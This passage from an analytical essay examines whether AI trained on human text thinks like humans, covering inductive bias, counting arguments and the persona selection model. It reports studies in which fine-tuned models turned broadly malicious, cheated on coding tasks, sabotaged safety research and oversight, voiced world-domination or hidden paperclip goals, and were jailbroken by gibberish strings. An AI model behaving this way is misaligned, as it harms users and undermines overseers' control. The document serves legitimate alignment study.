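When Pope denied that SGD picks at random among well-performing networks, he linked to *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues, 2021). The paper adapts mathematics from the physics of disordered materials to count the weight settings that fit all the training data in a simple learning problem. Each learned weight is either +1 or −1, and a second, hidden network supplies the correct labels.

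Almost all the solutions are isolated, with no others close by, and generalise poorly. Exponentially rarer ones lie in wide, dense regions of solutions and generalise well. An algorithm that sampled all solutions evenly would almost certainly end at an isolated one, but the search would take exponentially long. The efficient algorithms that Baldassi and colleagues tested ended in the dense regions. In one version of the problem, solutions exist once there are about 0.96 weights per training example, but dense regions appear only at about 1.10. Between those ratios, no algorithm seems able to find a solution efficiently.

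Small deep networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also ended in flat regions, where slight changes to the weights barely affect the error. But the count of isolated solutions comes from the model with binary weights.

One commenter on Bensinger's post replied that the paper, even if correct, only shows that the bias differs from what some people assumed. SGD would still sample from the low-loss settings, but with extra weight on broad, connected regions. Another commenter cited the finding that redrawing random weights gives nearly the same inductive bias as SGD. Pope answered that the bias in the physicists' paper comes from how solutions cluster in the space of weights. He doubted that plans written in a formal language cluster similarly, and counted the paper as evidence against a prior based on such a language.

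In the binary model, SGD-like methods avoid the solutions that an even draw would produce, so Pope's objection to a literal reading of "random" holds there. In the wide networks of the 2020 study, whose weights vary continuously, random draws and SGD gave almost the same functions, so the sampling picture describes them well once the draw is weighted properly. Pope's narrower claim also stands, since neither study connects the weighting to the length of a plan in Python or LISP.

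Neither result clearly gives a reason to be more or less worried. A commenter who broadly accepted the research on simplicity thought sampling with a simplicity bias was hardly more helpful for alignment than sampling without one. A region of weight space is broad if small changes to the weights don't change the network's answers, and that could be true of a network that writes ruthless plans as well as one that writes considerate ones.

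### Plans and the systems that generate them

Turner's objection to Bensinger applies however the weighting turns out. Training samples plan generators, and only the generators produce plans. In the notation used for functions, the probability of ending up with a generator g is

P(g | training) ∝ P(g) · t(g)

where P(g) is its probability under the network's inductive bias and t(g) is the probability that it meets the demands of training. When someone later asks for a plan for fast brain emulation, the probability of a given plan is the average, over all generators weighted in this way, of the probability that each one writes it. The plan's own chance of achieving emulation doesn't appear in the calculation. Lethal plans could make up nearly all the plans that would work, and still be rare among the plans that trained systems propose.

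A commenter accepted Turner's point but replied that whatever makes some plans succeed also affects which plan-generating systems get selected. Training rewards systems whose plans work, so if ruthless plans work better, systems that produce them should score better.

Suppose training consists of 1,000 tasks and keeps only generators that pass all of them. A ruthless generator always passes, while a considerate one has a 99% chance of passing each task and so about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. Selection therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the ruthless generator by about 23,000. The commenter's argument could thus be right even if ruthlessness helps very little on any single task.

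But if examiners catch the ruthless generator cheating in 1% of tasks and fail it, while the considerate one always passes, the same arithmetic favours the considerate one by a factor of 23,000. If the training tasks never offer a chance to gain by harming anyone, both always pass, and the inductive bias alone determines the odds. Which plans succeed therefore affects selection only through the tasks developers set and how they score the answers. Seizing power stations might help with brain emulation, for example, but a generator gets no credit for it while solving programming exercises in a sealed test environment.

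The commenter connected the argument to an asymmetry Yudkowsky had described. A false belief leads a system to make wrong predictions, which raise its loss, and SGD corrects the fault. A goal that agrees with the training score on every training case but departs from it elsewhere produces no such error. In the example, this is the case where both generators always pass, so selection makes both competent without favouring either one's attitude to people. The commenter admitted asserting, without argument, both the connection to Yudkowsky's point and the premise that most successful plans are bad.

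Yudkowsky has also made a stronger claim, that the danger lies in the plans and not in the details of the search that finds them. In a dialogue published by MIRI, he discussed an imaginary time machine that selects outputs that lead to more paperclips. Building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, and he stressed that this is a fact about the world, whatever device does the searching. On this view, any strong and effective enough search would be dangerous.

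The first part of this is true, since a plan has the same consequences no matter who thinks of it. But the conclusion depends on how the search ranks plans as well as on how strong the search is. The time machine ranks plans only by how many paperclips they produce, whereas Turner's safe chooser, searching just as thoroughly, would not choose the nanomachines. The claim applies to AI systems only if training produces generators that rank plans roughly as the time machine does, which again depends on P(g) and t(g).

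### An ideal predictor of human text

Training on human data doesn't settle what P(g) and t(g) favour, even though a system that learns to predict people must in some way contain a model of them. The Solomonoff inductor, the length-weighted predictor from the comments on Bensinger's post, shows why. As it processes human text, it discards every computer program that would have printed something different, and it predicts the next character by combining the weighted predictions of the remaining programs.

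Suppose an inductor that favours short programs has unlimited computing power and has processed the whole internet. A program that stores all the text would fit, but it would be very long. A far shorter program might simulate physics from the early universe onward and then specify where in that universe to read off the text. The simulation would include the people who wrote the text, down to their individual neurons, so Cannell was right that the inductor would in effect recreate human brains.

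The inductor would still not think like a person. The program would simulate people atom by atom, along with stars, bacteria and everything else in the universe, whereas people understand their friends without simulating their atoms. The inductor also has no plans of its own, so any plans it produces depend on how someone uses it.

If a Solomonoff predictor is given the opening pages of a research institute's proposal for brain emulation, it continues the text as its simulated writers would have, so the plan is human-like. AIXI instead uses this predictor to forecast the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, then picks the sequence with the highest expected reward. The simulated people no longer write the plan, but they still affect it because AIXI uses them to predict how real people would react and how they might try to interfere.

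The commenter who raised the example thought Cannell's argument implied too much, because if a simplicity prior and human data were enough to make a system safe, every system with both would be safe, including the one in the example. That would contradict the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Cannell had never claimed that a simplicity prior and human data were enough. He placed his hope in training a network to reproduce human sequences of thought, which in the example corresponds to continuing the institute's proposal, not to AIXI.

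A real network has a limited number of weights and can do only so much computation for each fragment of text, so it has to predict people by shortcuts rather than by simulating physics from the beginning of the universe. Human brains also work within tight limits and use shortcuts to predict other people. Cannell's case for human-like thought depends on the two sets of shortcuts being largely the same.

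## Whether predicting human text makes a system think like a human

Cannell expects a language model to end up with the brain's shortcuts because he regards pretraining as a kind of distillation. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he described language models as distillations of "aggregated human linguistic cortices" (the cortex is the outer layer of the brain, and parts of it handle language). He said that training one network on the output of others always clones the originals. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

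1. Human text is a trace of human thought.
2. Predicting the trace well requires reproducing the process that left it.
3. A network trained on the outputs of another comes to work as the other does, and a brain is a network.
4. A model that predicts human text well will therefore think in human ways, biases included.

Text records only part of the thinking that produced it. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and people who write angry letters rarely mention that they slept badly. Some text records things other than thought, such as a day's rainfall. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, quotes a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Both sides can accept this, because those processes include human thought as well as chemistry and the weather.

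The premise about copying is weaker for human text than for ordinary distillation. Engineers who distil one network into another choose the inputs and can often train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. In pretraining, the teachers are millions of different people, and the text omits most of what went into their brains before they wrote. It also records only the word each writer chose, without the probabilities of the alternatives. A huge amount of text makes up for some of this. Cannell compared the bigger models to human cortices trained for millennia, perhaps ten millennia for GPT-4. But more text mainly determines which outputs are right, and the premise is about how the network produces them.

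Cannell also had an argument that doesn't depend on distillation. He thinks physics permits only a narrow set of efficient solutions, so brains and artificial networks should arrive at much the same ones. A critic in the thread accepted that the two share some coding schemes, such as sparse coding, in which only a few units are active at a time, but didn't think this made them likely to learn the same concepts.

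### What the training loss measures

In pretraining, the model's loss at each token (a word or word fragment) is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a token at probability 1/2 costs one bit and a token at 1/4 costs two. Write p(x) for the probability that people continue the text with token x, and q(x) for the model's probability. The expected loss is then

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

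The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people are at that point. The second is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the human one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that after "the volunteers gave their written", people write "consent" half the time, and "agreement" and "permission" a quarter of the time each. The entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that swaps the probabilities of "consent" and "agreement" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, so its divergence is 0.25 bits. Training can remove the 0.25 bits but not the 1.5, because even a perfect predictor can't determine which word this writer will choose.

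The loss is therefore lowest when the model's distribution, given the text so far, exactly matches the human one. Janus, who wrote the essay *Simulators* under that pseudonym, is quoted in a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* as describing this objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". For a model trained on human text, that prior is a human prior over what to write. This gives the human-prior view good but limited formal support.

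A small divergence guarantees that the model gives similar outputs to people on inputs like those in its training text. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, if the divergence at some point in a text is D bits, the model's probability for any outcome differs from the human one by at most √(D · ln 2 / 2). With D at 0.01, that is just under six percentage points, so if people would write "consent" half the time, the model will write it between 44% and 56% of the time.

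The guarantee gets weaker as the text gets longer, because the divergences at successive tokens add up. Suppose that at every token the model has a 0.7% chance of writing something that no person would write there. This adds only about 0.01 bits per token to the loss, but the chance that the model writes a 1,000-token plan without any such token is about one in 1,000. The first such token might be a harmless oddity or the start of a step that no human planner would take, and the loss is the same either way. After that token, the text so far is one that people never produce, so the human distribution doesn't determine what comes next.

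The loss is also an average over the training text, so common situations count for much more than rare ones. If some kind of situation makes up a billionth of the text, a divergence of 20 bits there adds only 0.00000002 bits to the average. Tasks beyond human ability are an extreme case. The training text contains no successful design for fast whole-brain emulation, so the loss doesn't measure how a model would produce one. If someone asks a perfect predictor of human writing for such a design, it should produce what a person would write, which almost certainly wouldn't work. A model that does produce a working design is doing something other than matching the human distribution, and we can't infer from a low loss which working design it will produce.

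Finally, the formula includes only the model's probabilities, not how the model computes them. Many different sets of shortcuts might produce the same probabilities, and which set the network learns depends on its inductive bias.

### Predictors and imitators

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that the best mechanism for predicting human text is unlikely to be a human one. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A person writing the list can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to find the factors. If the smaller prime always comes first, the product determines the rest of the entry, so the entropy there is zero and any loss is divergence from the human distribution. For primes with hundreds of digits, matching that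 distribution would take mathematics that the person who wrote the list didn't need and probably couldn't do.

Yudkowsky uses the example of factoring large numbers to show that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it, though he doesn't expect GPT to factor them. He contrasts prediction with the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network tries to produce examples that another can't tell from real ones. The network producing the examples could choose the primes first, as the human author did.

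His more ordinary examples include the results section of a scientific paper, which reports an outcome that the scientists themselves may not have been able to predict. People also spend hours or days on some texts, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in perhaps a couple of hundred serial steps, depending on how many layers it has. Human mistakes make the task harder too, because a predictor has to work out which mistake a person will make, while the person can make it without knowing it is one. An actress who knows you well enough could reproduce your errors without being as error-prone as you are.

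Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a different task from being a human, and a harder one, so it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. In later reviews of the post, several readers accepted that training on human text doesn't cap a model at human ability but objected to the rest of the reasoning. One thought that the post argued for a modest claim, that the training task is a prediction task, and then asserted a bolder one about what the trained models are. Another defended the word "harder" by saying that almost every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, has room for performance above the human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it this way.

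On that reading, Yudkowsky is right about ability, but this does little to show that the model's thinking is alien. People also face tasks that no person can do perfectly, and they still think like people. One commenter's example was predicting what the light receptors in a human retina will register. As one of the reviewers pointed out, the conclusion that models think differently depends on whether their training task is different. The difference is clear for the list of primes but less clear for a letter of complaint, where guessing the next sentence well requires much the same understanding of grievances as the letter's writer had. Yudkowsky's examples show that an ideal predictor would have abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked, but it could also have those people's ways of thinking.

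Another of Yudkowsky's arguments addresses this possibility. Suppose you invent the nonsense words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and a powerful mind that has read your entire social media history gives "mongo" a 20% chance after hearing the others. He guesses that most of its effort would go into inferring exactly who is talking, and relatively little into being that person. He compares this to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip. Someone who predicts this well doesn't do so by behaving like flint and then working out which piece of flint to be.

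The flint comparison overlooks that flint, unlike a writer, doesn't reason, so a person can't predict it more easily by reasoning as it does. A language model has to predict millions of writers who share a great deal, from grammar and arithmetic to a dislike of being cheated. Learning what they share once and adjusting it for each writer should be much more efficient than learning each writer separately, and a network biased toward simple functions should favour it. Whether models work this way is the subject of research on simulated characters. But even if they do, the shared part could be a very good theory of people, and a model can use such a theory without thinking like a person.

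### Clouds, drunks and clock arithmetic

Bensinger's cloud example makes the same point as the flint example. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he adds that most ways of imitating humans successfully resemble a complicated, alien optimisation process that is good at imitation and may be good at much else, rather than a human who is somehow brilliant at imitating the internet. This is a counting argument, which treats an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities compatible with training lead to it.

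A counting argument about mechanisms has the same weakness as one about plans, since training doesn't give every possibility equal weight. A network that has learned to predict human text already contains a great deal of information about what people value. The relevant quantity is therefore how much more information it would need to think as people do, not the presumably enormous length of a description of human values written from scratch in a programming language. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features of the mechanism are still undetermined after training on text, and that only one combination is human in the ways that matter. If the features are independent and equally likely to go either way, as merely counting the alternatives roughly assumes, the chance of getting them all right is about one in a million. If they mostly depend on a single thing, such as whether the network uses its model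 of human judgement to make its own choices, the chance could be close to a half.

Cannell replied that the data in question are human thought, which suggests a reason to doubt the comparison with clouds. Being wet wouldn't help a program forecast clouds, but reasoning does help a system forecast the next step of an argument. If the argument is new, it may be hard to forecast that step at all without doing some of the reasoning.

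*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the machinery needed to be one person differs from the machinery needed to predict many individuals. It gives the example of an excellent actress who learns to predict the behaviour of each drunk in a bar, rather than to play a stereotypical drunk. She can learn to do this without getting drunk herself.

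*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, contains a good objection to this analogy. Simplicia brings up modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. She asks why the analogy wouldn't also imply that a network which predicts the answers to such problems isn't really doing modular arithmetic, just as the actress isn't really drunk. That conclusion would be false, because doing modular arithmetic is just reliably getting from the problems to the right answers, whereas being drunk involves more than saying what a drunk would say, including having alcohol in the blood.

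Whether a model inherits something by predicting it depends on what that thing is. Even arithmetic can be done in different ways. To do modular arithmetic, a child might count around a dial, while a network might turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Successful prediction comes close to guaranteeing that a model thinks like a human in the sense of giving the answers people would give to the kinds of question that appear in the training text, but prediction alone guarantees very little about whether the model uses the same intermediate steps.

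The consent step in a research plan shows why this is hard to settle for values. Knowing when a careful scientist would ask for consent is like knowing arithmetic, in that a model that always predicts it correctly has the knowledge. Caring whether the volunteer agreed is harder to classify. It could be a disposition to act in certain ways in every circumstance, including when nobody would find out. A model that reproduced the whole disposition would then care, but its training covers only the circumstances that people have written about. If caring also requires something like a feeling of discomfort when the volunteer says no, the model could lack that feeling, like the sober actress, even where its behaviour matches perfectly.

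### The alien children

The commenter asked Cannell about alien children to separate the contribution of human data from that of other things human minds share. Cannell at first overlooked the children and answered that aliens from an industrial civilisation on another planet would obviously be more alien than a language model. The commenter then pressed him on the children, who would grow up in a "crazy orphanage" on Earth.

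The commenter thought that every similarity Cannell had found between people and language models, such as similar learning algorithms and cognitive biases, would probably be greater between people and these children. Natural selection shaped the children's ancestors, who could build an industrial civilisation and presumably had to find food, avoid injury and cooperate. The children have some version of that inheritance as well as a human upbringing, whereas the model has only the human data. This answer assumes that evolution tends to give intelligent species similar minds, or at least that the similarities matter more than the differences.

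Cannell answered that the children would become earthlings, assuming that their brains were about the same size as ours and that their evolution had been reasonably parallel. As a precedent, he offered children from uncontacted tribes who grow up in a distant, technologically advanced society and become members of it. He regards minds as cultural software, so he compares human software on alien brains with human software on computer chips. He said that which of them would differ more from human software on "ape brains" depends on many cumbersome details.

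That precedent is weak evidence. The children in it have human genes, so it shows that a human brain can take up a different human culture, but not what would happen to a brain without those genes. It would support Cannell's answer only if culture supplied nearly everything important about a human mind.

Yudkowsky thinks that a good deal of what people learn depends on their built-in responses. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discuss whether a child who learns not to steal cookies acquires a real aversion to stealing or just learns to avoid getting caught. Yudkowsky compares this with a child who learns never to press a red button and doesn't discover that pressing it is fine as long as one also presses a blue one. He says people have all kinds of built-in responses to stealing and getting caught, but he doesn't expect them to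 have such responses to buttons.

If he is right, children from a species that never had private property might learn the rule against stealing the way people learn tax law, without a built-in response to theft. A language model would also learn it that way. It isn't obvious whether a mind with foreign instincts or a system with none would be closer to us. Some instincts would be better than none, such as a strong urge to protect the young of any species. Others would be much worse, such as an instinct to eat one's weakest offspring, and a species with that instinct might still develop industry.

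The answer also depends on whether we compare concepts, plans or motives. The language model may well be closer to people in what it writes, because it has read far more than any child could and its training corrected its probabilities at every token. Nobody adjusts the brains of the children in the orphanage to make their word choices match ours. The children might be closer to people in their motives, because they would know hunger or loneliness from experience. Faced with a choice that no film or website covers, they would partly fall back on the instincts of their own species. A language model would have to generalise from the text it had learned to predict, and two models with the same loss on that text could generalise differently.

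## Language models as simulators of human-like characters

People wrote most of the text that language models learn to predict, and a lot of it describes people. Predicting the next line of a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) also give the example of a fictional story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network needs some representation of David's ambition and how it compares with his loyalty. Marks et al. use the term "persona" for a character that a network has learned to simulate.

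According to one theory, pretraining teaches a network a huge number of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. On this view, someone who chats with Claude is mostly dealing with that character.

Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they are describing their own product. They don't claim the idea is new, and they credit Andreas (2022), Janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025). Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter public summary, presents human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. This view is convenient for Anthropic, which sells a personable assistant, but some of the best evidence for it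 comes from researchers elsewhere, including at OpenAI.

The theory that language models simulate human-like characters is weaker than Cannell's claim that networks work much like brains. A sober actress can play a man who is drunk in every way that affects the scene. Similarly, the theory could be true of a network with thoroughly alien internals, as long as the human-like character determines what the system does.

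### How a training example changes the Assistant

Pretraining leaves the network with a probability for each kind of character that the Assistant might be. A training example consists of an input x, such as a user's request, and an output y, the reply that developers reinforce. The theory predicts that training on the pair will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. Written as Bayes' theorem, the rule is

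P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

where P(c) is the probability of character c before the example and P(y | x, c) is the probability that c would give that reply. This has the same form as the earlier formula for plan generators, with characters in place of generators.

Suppose the user asks for some ordinary code and the reply contains a security hole that nobody requested. With invented figures, two such examples change the probabilities like this:

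| Character | Before training | Chance of adding the hole | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 98.9% | 0.1% | 39.7% | 0.3% |
| Careless | 1% | 10% | 40.2% | 28.5% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 50% | 20.1% | 71.2% |

One example makes malice about 200 times as probable as it was, but carelessness is still the more likely explanation. After a second example, malice is much more likely than carelessness.

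If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have supplied it, so the reply would hardly have changed the odds of each one. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they keep the bad replies in the training data but rewrite the requests to ask for them. Marks and colleagues credit the technique to Wichers and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2025), and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which is unlikely to turn the child into a bully.

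### From insecure code to general malice

In the experiment behind this example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with replies that contained vulnerabilities. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. When the training requests asked for insecure code, the same replies did not produce broad misalignment, as the update rule predicts.

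In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set and then gave it 44 prompts, including a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

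Training on wrong answers in any subject made the models broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers left them aligned. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than blatant ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on breaking that training. It also occurs without bad text to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its written reasoning,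 while the retrained versions sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy".

Not every kind of bad training has this result. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, 25% bad health advice was enough to cause misalignment, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. A model that learned to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on their main measure of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In a stronger result, Anthropic reports that Claude began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination after being trained to cheat on coding tasks. Asking Claude to cheat during training removed the effect there too.

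A commenter under the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory would have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from people who never learned to write it securely and mean no harm. If GPT-4o had stayed well-meaning after fine-tuning on such code, the commenter argued, supporters of the theory would have said the model had correctly inferred that the programmer was careless. One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. By his estimate, about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. He added that the theory predicts only more malicious behaviour than in the original model, which can happen even if carelessness remains the likelier explanation.

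The table supports his second point, since one example raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 20% and carelessness is still more likely. But the commenter was right that an explanation found afterwards is weaker evidence than a prediction. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, stating for instance that the United States had 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was difficult to reinterpret.

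The update rule is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Taken literally, it predicts far too large a change. With the figures in the table, ten examples would make malice about a million times as probable as carelessness, and Betley and colleagues used 6,000. Yet the author who replied to the commenter described broadly malicious behaviour in models trained this way as quite rare. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong, given the data, to say that fine-tuning a network amounts to conditioning its predictions on new evidence.

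### The "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o

If fine-tuning selects a character that already exists, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the network. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activity from text like that used in pretraining and obtained 2.1 million features. Then they compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had increased in a way that looked relevant.

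To test whether a feature caused the misalignment or only accompanied it, Wang and colleagues artificially strengthened or weakened it while the model was writing, a technique called steering. Ten features stood out. Strengthening the most powerful one made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the other nine are related to sarcasm and satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

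The change in this feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the tests of fine-tuning data. The feature's activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning used something the models had learned in pretraining. But different data activated different mixtures of the ten features and produced different kinds of bad behaviour, and no model's behaviour matched that of any single feature, so the results don't show that the models had taken on a single, coherent villainous character.

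In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering previously well-behaved models with individual features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the text most responsible for these features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

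*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. A few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in the length of the replies. Wang and colleagues had earlier reported a similarly quick cure, in which 35 training steps on secure code left only 0.1% of answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges or thresholds scored the same answers, and calls the reason for such broad generalisation "contested". The exact percentages therefore deserve less trust than the basic finding, which several groups have reproduced.

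### Why the broad lesson can be the simpler one

After GPT-4o was trained to insert security holes in code, it became malicious in other contexts too. It could have learned only to insert the holes and remained pleasant otherwise. Because that narrow habit fits the training data as well as general malice does, the model's inductive bias must explain why the malice spread.

Personas suggest an explanation that combines the two predictions about advanced AI. Suppose that a pretrained network already contains a malicious character, and that describing the change needed to select it takes 10 bits. Suppose also that confining the malice to code takes another 10 bits, because the network has to learn when not to be malicious. If every extra bit halves the weight, broad malice is 1,024 times as likely as malice confined to code. In a network that had never processed human text, the narrow malice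 would probably be more likely, because there would be no malicious character to select and a rule about code would be much shorter than a specification of malice toward people in general.

The figures are invented, but like the two languages for writing plans, they illustrate that what counts as simple depends on the concepts already available. Pretraining gives a network human concepts, so someone could accept that training favours simple solutions and still expect human-like results, at least where some human-like character fits the training data.

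Several findings fit this account. Wang and colleagues produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a single number per answer. They took this as a sign that misalignment is "easy to specify" and may already be represented in the model. They also describe experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter can change the matrix only by the product of one column of numbers and one row, which is about the smallest adjustment of this type.

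Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked more directly for the narrow alternative. They fine-tuned a model on one narrow task with various learning schedules to see whether any reached a different solution. None of their strong runs achieved better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict how well the fine-tuned model would score on particular questions from the activity that the test questions alone produced before fine-tuning, so the network's state at that point evidently matters a great deal. But a search over learning schedules can miss solutions, so the narrow one may exist but be hard to reach.

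Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about ordinary post-training. Pretraining teaches the network to simulate agents with many different goals, and developers then train it to give replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly give. Reusing the machinery for simulating people should be easier than building another kind of agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

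The argument is weaker when no persona could do what training rewards. Marks and colleagues give as examples systems that process genomic data or directly operate hundreds of factories at once. Fast whole-brain emulation may be another.

### The Assistant before post-training

Helpful AI assistants were rare in human writing until recently, unlike familiar characters such as villains. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) investigates what a network builds the assistant character from. Several of the researchers also work at Anthropic, but they studied models from other companies (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

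They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive mind. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 replies. They then averaged the network's internal activity over the replies in which the model played the role well enough, representing each role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the model's default behaviour.

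Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, captured 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction that captured the most variation was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other theatrical or fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other, with the default Assistant very close to them. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the line from the average role to the default Assistant. When they steered the models away from the Assistant, the models became more likely to claim another identity. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, began to say it was born in São Paulo.

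Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis existed before post-training. They took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models. Base models are not trained to answer as the Assistant, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to", and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. When they steered toward the Assistant, more continuations described therapists, consultants and other helping professions, and fewer described speakers with a religious purpose. They concluded that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and later acquires associations such as being an AI.

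The steering experiment supports this well, because steering along a direction with no meaning in the base model should not have changed its speakers' jobs so systematically. The similarity between Gemma's base and post-trained models is weaker evidence. Their main directions were nearly identical, but Lu and colleagues had both models process the same replies, written by the post-trained model, so some of the agreement may come from the text itself. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

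Models can still drift away from the Assistant character after post-training. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The further a role was from the Assistant, the more likely a model playing it was to answer a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

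Language models can also simulate characters that aren't human. When Anthropic researchers made Claude Opus 4 start its reasoning with a remark about hiding its goal, it went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded that goal. If they are right, the goal came from human writing, and a prior over human text also includes the murderous robots that people have imagined.

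### Mistakes that no person would make

Some behaviour fits the theory badly. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and others have failed to count the letter R in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, then apologised and changed its answer again. Researchers can also find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and these strings seem unlikely to persuade any human character.

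Marks and colleagues reply that a character can say something false for different reasons. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. In both cases, the line is still the author's best attempt at the character. That reading would be mistaken only if the number served some unrelated purpose, such as a coded message. They attribute the strange errors to limited ability and describe the gibberish attacks as exploiting bugs in the simulation, as if someone had made the novelist drunk.

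Treating alien behaviour as a failed attempt to be human-like is reasonable for counting letters, which is hard for networks because they process text in fragments. But it makes the theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour then supports the theory and alien behaviour hardly counts against it. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which errors will vanish as models improve. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the evidence from inside networks. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case studies will overrepresent the inherited ones.

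### Shoggoths, operating systems and routers

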